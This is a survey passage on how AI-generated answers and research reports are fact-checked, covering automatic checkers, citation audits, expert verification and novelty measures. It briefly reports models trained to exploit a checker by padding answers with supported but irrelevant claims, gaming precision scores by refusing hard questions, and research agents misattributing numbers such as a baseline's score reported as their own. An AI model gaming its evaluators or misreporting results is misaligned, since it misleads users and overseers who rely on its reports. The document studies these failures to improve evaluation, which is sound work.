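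People recruited online and working without help were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was run 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

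The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people judge these 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate than people were. They compared nine forms of help with a group that had none. Only one form significantly improved people's accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. In that form, people saw the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

The search results and quotes helped on sentences that the AI judged correctly, raising people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI got wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right, but fell significantly below the unassisted level where it was wrong. The gain and the loss largely offset each other, much as with the explanations that Irons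 and colleagues tested. A version in which the AI argued for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed accuracy, perhaps because people ignored the long text.

The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote of people who had the search results and quotes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since many of these people could have taken part in the earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the advantage might shrink on new sentences.

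People offered a bonus for accuracy, equal to their hourly rate, were just as likely to follow the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw its reasoning. Experience changed the results more. In a later round, raters from the same pool who had had more practice were right 82.7% of the time without help on the full set of sentences. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, search results and quotes no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

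## Automatic checkers and how they are tested

Checking answers by hand is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check biographies that language models had written. Checking each biography cost about $4, although most were only 110 to 150 words long. Researchers who want to compare many models therefore use software to check the answers. This makes large tests affordable, but the software usually contains a language model and can also make mistakes.

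### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes of Ganymede: "Galileo discovered it in 1610, and it is larger than Mercury and Mars." Most checkers would process the sentence in five steps:

1. Split it into atomic facts: Galileo discovered it, the discovery was in 1610, it is larger than Mercury, and it is larger than Mars.
2. Make each fact self-contained, here by replacing "it" with "Ganymede".
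3. Search for evidence on each fact, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the fact.
5. Combine the verdicts. Ganymede is smaller than Mars, so three facts out of four pass and the sentence scores 75%.

A checker that judged the sentence as a whole would fail it, just as it would if all four facts were wrong. In the biographies by ChatGPT, 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

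The first two steps can change what the answer said. For *VERIFACT* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE, a checker from 2024, had extracted from models' answers. About 13% of the facts were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE dropped the condition, so it checked a prediction that the answer had not made. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 links per answer, such as a statement that one thing caused another. Liu and colleagues built a checker that uses three language models to look for these gaps and then repairs them, which reduced missing links by 37%.

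### Formulas for citations and facts

For answers with citations, the two usual scores are:

citation coverage = sentences whose citations together support all their claims / sentences that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support something in their sentence / all citations

Software needs a more exact rule for "support something". Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counts a citation as precise only if two conditions hold. First, all the sources cited for the sentence must together entail it. Second, either that citation's source must entail the sentence alone, or the other sources must not entail it on their own. A citation that supports half of a sentence is therefore not precise if no cited source supports the other half. Mody's code at first omitted the first condition, and adding it lowered precision from 0.56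 to 0.51 on the same set of answers.

An answer's FActScore is the fraction of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over the questions it answers. This assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by refusing difficult questions or by writing one safe sentence.

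F1@K, which came with SAFE, adds a measure of recall. It treats *K* supported facts as enough for a full answer:

*P* = *S*/*T*

*R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

With *K* = 20, an answer that consists of one correct fact has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1@K is about 0.10. An answer with 24 supported facts out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89. Liu and colleagues point out that one fixed *K* cannot suit both a question that needs three facts and one that needs fifty. F1@K also doesn't measure whether the facts are the ones the reader needed.

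### FActScore, SAFE and MiniCheck

FActScore began as a test of biographies against Wikipedia. In its first results, which relied on human checkers, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest.

"Unsupported" did not always mean "false". Of 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity that Min, Krishna and colleagues examined, seven were claims they would have expected Wikipedia to mention but it did not, such as an actor's donations to charity. Three more were the annotators' mistakes. The researchers also built an automatic version, whose estimates of a model's overall score were within 2% of the human result. This is weaker evidence that its single verdicts are accurate, because a wrongly accepted fact and a wrongly rejected one cancel out in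 the total.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how later checkers extended the method beyond biographies. SAFE rewrites vague references, removes facts that are irrelevant to the question, and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

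*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) deals only with the fourth step, judging whether a given document supports a given claim. To train a small model to combine information from several sentences, the researchers had GPT-4 write training examples. For each atomic fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only in combination. It then wrote one document with all the sentences, and others with one of them missing. The best MiniCheck model scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole benchmark cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

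These percentages are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, however few of the claims are wrong.

Tang and colleagues also found little reason to split claims before judging them. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* offers a likely reason why studies disagree on this. Splitting improved accuracy when each part came with its own evidence, but not when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found a risk in leaving claims whole, as a model repeatedly accepted claims with several parts on evidence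 for only some of them.

MiniCheck accepts a claim if at least one document supports it. The verdict that two film directors come from different countries needs evidence from four passages, so it would fail this test unless someone first joined those passages into one document. Tang and colleagues say that none of the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact needs evidence from widely separated places or several documents. A good score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence that a checker can handle answers synthesised from many sources.

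### The newest scores

Progress on that benchmark has been slow. In January, *InFi-Check* (2026) still described MiniCheck as the state of the art for supported-or-unsupported verdicts, with ClearCheck and FactCG among its rivals. *GauntletScore* (2026), published in November, reports 79.5% on an eleven-dataset version of the benchmark and says that this matches the best published checkers. On the original ten datasets it averages 78.7%, four points above MiniCheck's average in 2024. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, it scores 60.0% against MiniCheck's 59.0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

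*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares checkers on the whole task, from splitting an answer into claims to giving a verdict. The table gives the results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The false support rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker marks as supported. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported labels. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

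| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | False support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

The older checkers treat each claim separately, so ten claims about one person can lead to ten overlapping searches. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, EAVer, that groups claims about the same subject. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches once for the group and keeps a short note of the results for later claims.

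Even so, EAVer passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The comparison also covers less of the benchmark for FActScore than for EAVer. Zheng and colleagues scored verdicts only on claims that closely matched the wording of one in the human list, and FActScore often split answers into claims differently from the human annotators.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) weighs the evidence differently, using a checker called FactReasoner that puts all the answer's facts and the retrieved passages into one graph. Links show whether a passage supports or contradicts a fact or another passage. FactReasoner starts every fact at a probability of 50% and calculates a new probability from the whole graph. Unlike FActScore, it does not assume that sources never conflict. However, the graph does not link the answer's facts to each other, so it cannot represent the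 order in which the answer presents them.

### True statements in a misleading order

MontageLie, the benchmark in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tests that. Its 1,303 items come from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model lists the events in each summary, a program shuffles them by a set amount, and the model writes them up as if they had happened in the new order.

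Suppose Mara resigned from a bicycle maker, the company then cut her old team's budget, and two colleagues left. A misleading account could list the cut first, then the two departures, then Mara's resignation, as if the cut had driven her out. It would contain the same atomic facts as an account in the true order, so both would have a FActScore of 100%.

The results are given as AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen accurate text above a randomly chosen misleading one. Random guessing would score 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and the best of the evaluators that check a text piece by piece reached 56.6%. GPT-4o mini, the model used in the FActScore test, reached 64.2% when it compared the whole text with its source.

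DoveScore, which the same researchers propose, separates events from descriptions and also checks the order of events:

DoveScore = *α* · *E* · *O* + (1 − *α*) · *D*

*E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and *α* is the share of facts that are events. *O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the misleading story about Mara, the source supports all three events and the one description (that the company makes bicycles), so *E* and *D* are 1 and *α* is 0.75. Two of the three event pairs are in the wrong order, so *O* is 1/3. The story scores 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the true account scores 1.

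DoveScore reached 65.3% on the benchmark, more than 8 points above the best earlier piece-by-piece method but only one point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. On the subtlest reorderings it scored 57.9%, slightly below the best existing evaluator. All the language models in this test are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better with whole texts. However, a better model would not help a method detect reorderings if the method discards the order before judging.

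### Checking against a summary

A checker also needs the right text to compare an answer with. Some systems shorten retrieved pages before the model answers, to reduce computation. If a language model writes the shortened version, the answer's citations may point to that summary instead of the original page.

Mody measured the difference this makes. One compressor, in the style of a system called RECOMP, cut the retrieved text to about 8% of its length, and a language model then answered 944 questions from the result. Citation precision was 0.86 when an automatic checker compared the answers with the summaries, but 0.12 when it compared them with the original passages. Checking against the original passages also raised the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 88%. One answer gave the number of state parks in Virginia as 34 and cited a document with the same number, but that document was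 the compressor's summary, which had no link to a page where a reader could confirm the figure.

Some of the claims counted in the 88% may be true. The summaries did not record where their sentences came from, so Mody's program took the ten passages with the most similar wording and looked for one that supported the summary by itself. It could miss a paraphrase, or a summary that correctly combined two passages. Precision was only 0.51 even when the model answered from the full text, so compression cannot explain all of the low score. A second automatic checker found a similar gap on a sample of 100 questions (0.78 against 0.13), but no human checked either result.

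Copying whole sentences from the pages, with their sources attached, kept precision at 0.49 when the target was a quarter of the original length. The model then gave the expected answer less often than with the full text, but a reader could still follow each citation back to a real page.

### Tracing an error to the step that made it

Summaries of summaries make this problem worse. A system may condense a book into chapter summaries, those into summaries of longer parts, and those into one page. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) represents such a process as a graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow runs from each input text to the text the model wrote from it.

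VeriTrail starts with a claim in the final output and works backwards. It picks out sentences in the direct inputs that bear on the claim, judges whether they support it, and moves to the inputs those sentences were generated from. If a chapter summary supports the claim but the chapter doesn't, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the summary. The search ends at the original text, or earlier if the claim is judged unsupported a set number of times in a row.

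Checking each intermediate text separately would take a lot of work, since one process in the study produced more than 100,000 of them. It could also miss claims that several texts support only in combination, such as the verdict on the two film directors.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 books and on answers from 1,479 news articles. When VeriTrail stopped at the first failure, its balanced accuracy was 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. A larger version of MiniCheck scored about 69% on both. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the full source text at once, scored 60.8% and 57.6%.

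The stopping rule affects how far users can rely on VeriTrail's warnings. With the strict rule, VeriTrail caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims about books, but fewer than half of its warnings were right. Requiring three failures in a row raised the share of correct warnings to about three-quarters but lowered the share of unsupported claims caught to 70.8%.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors in deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. These systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Typically, searchers extract material from pages, researchers write notes from it, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The algorithm takes a faulty sentence in the report and examines the agent that wrote it:

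1. Find everything in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If it isn't enough, the error is a hallucination.
2. Identify the citations attached to each supporting passage.
3. Set aside passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
4. Identify the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these no longer support it, its citations are insufficient.

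If the sentence passes, the algorithm moves to whichever agent wrote the supporting passages and runs the same test there. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, most of them faulty or missing citations. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in more of the researcher agent's sentences (70.8%) than the orchestrator's (30.9%), but much of what the researcher wrote never reached the report. The most reliable components dealt with one page at a time. Only 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages had lost necessary context, while 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries of several pages contained a mistake. This fits the view that errors enter when a model combines sources, although the test for extracts was also easier.

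This led to two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other instructed it not to use information without citations. Each raised citation coverage from 64.5% to about 70%, with no visible loss in report quality. The standard errors are around four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The algorithm also makes mistakes. In a test on 50 sentences, its verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time.

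### When the checker makes more mistakes than the model

An imperfect checker is more useful when the model it checks makes more errors. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims, a figure assumed for illustration, and wrongly passes 36% of unsupported ones, about the same share as EAVer. If 60% of a model's claims are supported, roughly ChatGPT's rate in 2023, about 20% of the checker's warnings are false alarms. If 94% are supported, 71% of the warnings are false alarms, because there are few unsupported claims to catch and many supported ones to reject by mistake.

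The same checker would also make models look more alike. A model with 90% of its claims supported would score 84.6%, and one with 94% would score 86.8%, so a real difference of four points would shrink to about two. The ranking would still be right if the checker had the same error rates for both models, but it could reverse if the checker accepted one model's writing style more readily.

Amatya and colleagues found that choices about the checker outweighed differences between models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods for making models more factual, and compared the results with the untrained model. Apart from a small gain on biographies and a misleading result from single-sentence answers, no method improved the model significantly. By contrast, changing the evidence from web search to Wikipedia lowered the precision of longer biographies by about 20 points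 and changed the ranking. Setting *K* differently changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Grading a set of short answers with a second language model changed up to a third of the labels.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. It was too strict in this test, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it accepted half of all unsupported claims. The two studies used different texts and procedures, so a checker's error rate in one setting is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

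The checkers are strict partly because they give a true claim the same label as a false one when their search finds no evidence. Poor evidence can be worse than none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a leading commercial model judged claims less accurately with retrieved documents than with the claim alone. An agent that searched repeatedly did better on one dataset, but still did far worse than it did with evidence selected by humans.

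Repeating a test does not reveal errors that a judge makes on every run. In *ElementCheck* (2026), three further runs of the judging step produced nearly identical results, with a balanced accuracy of about 71.5% each time. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the newer Qwen3.6-27B raised balanced accuracy to 75.1%.

The risk grows when developers train a model to score well with a checker, because the model can learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. One of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested rewards a model for supported claims, largely regardless of whether those claims answer the question. After this training, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

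## Audits of citations and research reports

To audit an AI product, researchers collect its answers to realistic questions and check how many meet a standard they have chosen. Fewer answers pass when the standard is stricter.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an influential early audit. Human raters checked answers from four products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation coverage), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision). Coverage was lower partly because uncited sentences count against it. The figures are now out of date, but auditors still use both measures.

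### From a working link to a supported fact

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents. Their software pairs each link with its sentence, then checks whether the link opens, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the sentence's facts. A language model judges the last two. The researchers calibrated its verdicts on facts by reviewing 50 to 100 of those verdicts by hand.

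| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Average of all 11 commercial models | 97.8% | 88.9% | 54.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and skims the page applies only the first two tests. For GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and about 94% of the pages were relevant, but fewer than half supported the facts. The three open models in the study often failed earlier, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. The paper describes 130 questions, but its reported success rates are what 30 questions per model would give, so the samples may be small.

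A sentence fails the last test if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a sentence that failed may still be true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI answers in Google's search results, separates these cases. A language model labels each claim "clear" if the sources support it, "incorrect" if they contradict it, "omitted" if they don't mention it and "ambiguous" if they disagree with one another.

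The judge in that audit is also given all of an answer's sources at once. Onweller and colleagues compare each sentence with one page at a time, so, as with MiniCheck, a correct conclusion drawn from two pages can fail on both. Their software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not apply to. Both choices probably lower the scores, and comparing one page at a time affects synthesised claims most.

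The same problem complicates the study's most striking result. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model confuses pages more often when its input contains more of them. But a model that has read more pages may also write more sentences that combine several of them, and a test that checks against one page at a time would fail these sentences even if they were correct. Some scores may also rest on very few citations. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 with ten calls, for example, are consistent with a sample of only 39. The experiment gives no sign that more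 searching makes citations more reliable, but it can't show how much of the drop comes from careless writing and how much from combining more pages.

### Support that readers can't see

Quotations are much easier to audit. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that adds scientific evidence and personal accounts to health posts. Software matched 96.7% of 621 quotes to their sources, either word for word or as close paraphrases. A doctor reviewed the 20 that failed and found that 11 followed from their sources. Syntheses of several sources could not be checked quote by quote, so the doctor alone judged whether they were medically accurate, which does not establish whether the sources supported them.

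Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, which searches discussions on Reddit and combines comments into one answer. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each, then checked 2,000 atomic claims from the answers. For each claim, they collected three tiers of evidence:

1. comments quoted in the answer
2. comments listed as sources but not quoted
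3. the eight comments closest in meaning to the claim among those that were in the retrieved discussions but not shown to the user

A claim supported only by the third tier has a basis on Reddit, but a reader can't find that basis by following the answer's citations. The second tier can't have added much, because about 97% of listed comments were also quoted.

Goyal and colleagues used two automatic checkers. A version of MiniCheck found no support in any tier for 28.8% of the claims, while GPT-4o mini found none for 11.0%. Both found no support for 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%. The checkers' agreement was moderate on quoted comments but barely better than chance on the third tier. The researchers therefore don't treat either checker as correct. The true rate may even fall outside the range from 8.7% to 31.1%, since both checkers can make the same mistake. The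 ranking of topics varied less between checkers, and both found the most unsupported claims for financial questions.

An answer can also pass every citation test and still misrepresent the discussion it draws on. Goyal and colleagues found that the highest-scoring comment in a discussion had nearly three times the lowest-scoring comment's odds of being selected, after adjusting for features such as comment length and age. Comments that described personal experience were less likely to be selected.

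Asking the same question again often produces different evidence. Two runs about five hours apart used exactly the same source posts only 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities, and 24.6% of the time for those from small communities. When the sources were the same, the answers were usually almost identical, so most of the variation came from the search step. An audit based on one run therefore can't establish what the next user will see.

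### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Some AI agents run their own experiments and write papers about them, so the sources for their numbers are files the agents produced. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines papers from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote one follow-up to each of 15 recent scientific papers, making 135 submissions. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of them on research integrity. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents had invented results or misreported real ones.

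They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result described in the paper, 47 came from the wrong source and six were not in the files. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an error rate. Another reported a baseline method's score as that of its proposed method. In a third, a supposed result matched only the running time of a step. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Even the numbers missing from the files may not have been invented, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

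Here too, fewer results pass as the test becomes stricter. Of the 211 numbers presented as results, 208 appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but only 158 appeared as the result the paper described. Searching the files for a number is a weak test, as is checking that a link opens, and would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. It also tests ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if none of them matches as well. It certified 85 numbers, 78 of them correctly attributed. Most of the uncertified numbers were also correctly attributed, so failure to certify a number is a reason to check it further rather than evidence of a mistake. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct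 numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the stricter checker accepted seven.

The pass rate for whole papers also depends on the judge. When the researchers regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 and different software, 12 passed on integrity, whereas six had passed under the original judge. Human labels also varied, with one annotator who relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels giving the same label 75% of the time.

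This audit was possible because the benchmark published the agents' working files. Ding and colleagues found that most AI research systems do not release the seeds or execution records outsiders would need to reproduce a run.

### Accuracy by type of statement

The audits so far give no separate accuracy scores for retrieved and synthesised statements. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The paper describes a research system of the same name from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. The system stores summaries of their findings in a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. At the end, it writes three or four reports. An average run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each statement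 in a report cites either a paper or the code for an analysis.

The researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them into results of data analysis, findings from the literature, and syntheses that interpreted the two together. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support in the literature, and as refuted if their own work led to a different result. The scientists could answer "unsure" at first, but if the wording made them unsure, the researchers clarified the statement and asked for a definite verdict.

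The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they were testing whether each statement was accurate, not whether its citation supported it.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Matching count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

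The counts are inferred from the percentages and add up to the 102 statements tested. The Wilson intervals show how uncertain the rates are, assuming the statements are independent random samples. For synthesis, the data are compatible with an accuracy rate anywhere from about one third to three quarters.

The difference between synthesis and the other two types is less likely to be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 2% for a gap at least this large if all three types were equally accurate. The test also assumes that the statements are independent, but statements in the same report often depend on the same analysis, so one mistaken idea could account for several of the eight refuted syntheses. The sample is good evidence that synthesis was the weakest part of these three reports, but it is too small to give a reliable error rate for Kosmos and can't give one for AI systems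 in general.

The choice of evaluators adds some doubt, because the paper's abstract describes them as independent scientists, but its statement of contributions credits several co-authors with evaluating the output. A synthesis can also fail for reasons that don't apply to a calculation. Evaluators noted that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims, and the researchers suspect that it confused statistical significance with scientific importance.

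In one case study, Kosmos drew too strong a conclusion from accurate numbers. It analysed molecules in the brains of mice that scientists had put into a cold, hibernation-like state. Its estimates of change for the 15 molecules compared were almost identical to the scientists' own. Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the production of new ones. But the data recorded the amounts at only one moment, and ruling out new production would have required measurements over time, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge. Rerunning the calculations would not reveal this error.

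### How well experts check reports

The scores for Kosmos also depend on how well the experts checked its claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts do such checks, using PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in their fields. Each student wrote six research questions within their specialism, and three deep research systems wrote reports answering them. The student chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident about checking. They then judged about 40 sentences per report, selected for their importance and risk of error, and had to check them against the wider literature, not just the sources the report cited.

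The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the sentences. They made 120 of these wrong by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, removing a qualification or changing what a citation was said to show. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that full payment depended on passing them, but they got only 87 of the 143 right (60.8%).

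This score mostly reflects errors that the students missed. The planned mix was four unsupported claims for each supported one, but the final set had slightly more than five, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students caught between 53% of the 120 errors (64), if they recognised all 23 supported claims, and 73% (87), if they wrongly rejected all 23.

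The experts' 39% error rate cannot be applied to AI reports in general, because the test set included altered claims. Without them, 27% of the claims were unsupported, and even that figure comes from a sample that favoured risky claims. At that rate, if the students recognised every supported claim and caught 53% of the errors, they would judge about 87% of claims correctly but still miss nearly half of the errors. The evaluators of Kosmos may have done better because they had to reproduce results or find evidence for them. If they also missed errors, however, its reports were less accurate than the scores suggest.

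Adding more experts may not help much, because expertise is often narrow. In a pilot, annotators who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes when they checked reports on retrieval-augmented generation. A second annotator whose specialism differed even slightly from the first's often deferred to them, so agreement increased but accuracy did not. Checking a single difficult claim could take hours, and attention declined over long sessions.

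### Judging a dispute

Huang and colleagues then changed the task, using a method they call "audit-then-score". Each claim starts with an expert's label. An AI agent checks the claim independently, and if it disagrees with the label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons. The expert compares the two cases and changes the label if the agent's is stronger. The researchers then score the agent against the updated labels.

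The students did this with three agents in turn. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first audit, 85.3% in the second and 90.9% in the third. The paper's four rounds are these three audits and the round in which the students worked alone.

In the first audit, the agent alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims (73%), so the students with its evidence did better than either the students or the agent alone. On 40 claims the student was at first wrong and the agent was right, and the student switched to the right answer on 32. On another 23 the student was at first right and the agent was wrong, and the student kept the right answer on 19. The students did not know how accurate each agent was, but the researchers had told them that both sides could be mistaken.

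Judging a dispute is easier than starting from scratch. Someone checking alone has to suspect that a claim is wrong, find the relevant papers and work out which detail matters. In a dispute, the expert already knows which claim needs attention and can start with the specific evidence in the agent's case. The expert still has to decide whether that evidence is sound, but does not have to find all of it.

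The time the students spent is consistent with this. Their initial check of 621 claims took 65.5% of the total expert effort. The first audit covered 361 claims and took 21.1%, so the effort per claim fell by nearly half. In the next two audits, the effort per claim was about 70% below the original level. Some of the saving came from the students having already read the reports and much of the evidence.

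Familiarity may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. No comparison group rechecked the same claims without an agent, so the experiment can't show how much a second look alone would have achieved. Some evidence suggests it would not have been enough. On 16 claims both the student and the first agent were wrong, and the students corrected none of them in that round. These may have been the hardest claims, but they also show a weakness of the method, which is that if the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there may be no dispute to prompt another look.

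The final labels form a benchmark for testing automatic checkers. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on it, and SAFE scored 55.9%. That comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because two of the three agents whose arguments shaped the labels were versions of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to an agent's style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates change more than 5% of the verdicts.

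## Measuring how new a text or an idea is

An AI-written report can pass every audit and still contain nothing new. Researchers who test for novelty can compare an output's wording or its ideas with those of earlier work. A program can compare wording exactly and on a huge scale, but comparing ideas takes judgement.

### Counting unseen word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. The simplest measure of a text's novelty is the share of its n-grams that are absent from a reference corpus, meaning a fixed collection of earlier text:

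n-gram novelty = n-grams in the text that are absent from the corpus / all n-grams in the text

Suppose the corpus contains only two sentences, "Coffee lowers the risk of gout" and "Exercise lowers the risk of stroke in older adults". One model writes, "Exercising makes strokes less likely among elderly people." This paraphrases the second sentence but shares no words with the corpus, so its novelty is 100% for every *n*. Another model writes, "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke in older adults." This is a new claim, and worth knowing if true, but all seven of its 3-grams are in the corpus, so its 3-gram novelty is zero. Its shortest new sequence is "Coffee lowers the risk of stroke", the only one of its four 6-grams that is not in the corpus.

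People also repeat short sequences by chance, so a novelty score means little without human writing to compare it with. McCoy and colleagues made this comparison in the 2021 RAVEN study, using small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) reports that 2–3% of the models' 2-grams were new, compared with 6% in human text, but that the models' longer sequences were new more often than people's.

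Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in larger models. They searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), using an index called a suffix automaton. A search follows one link in the index for each token of the query, so search time doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. In text written by the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, 8% of 2-grams were new, compared with 5% in human text. For 10-grams, the figures were 93% and 98%. Many of the long copied passages were software licences and routine code, which programmers also copy.

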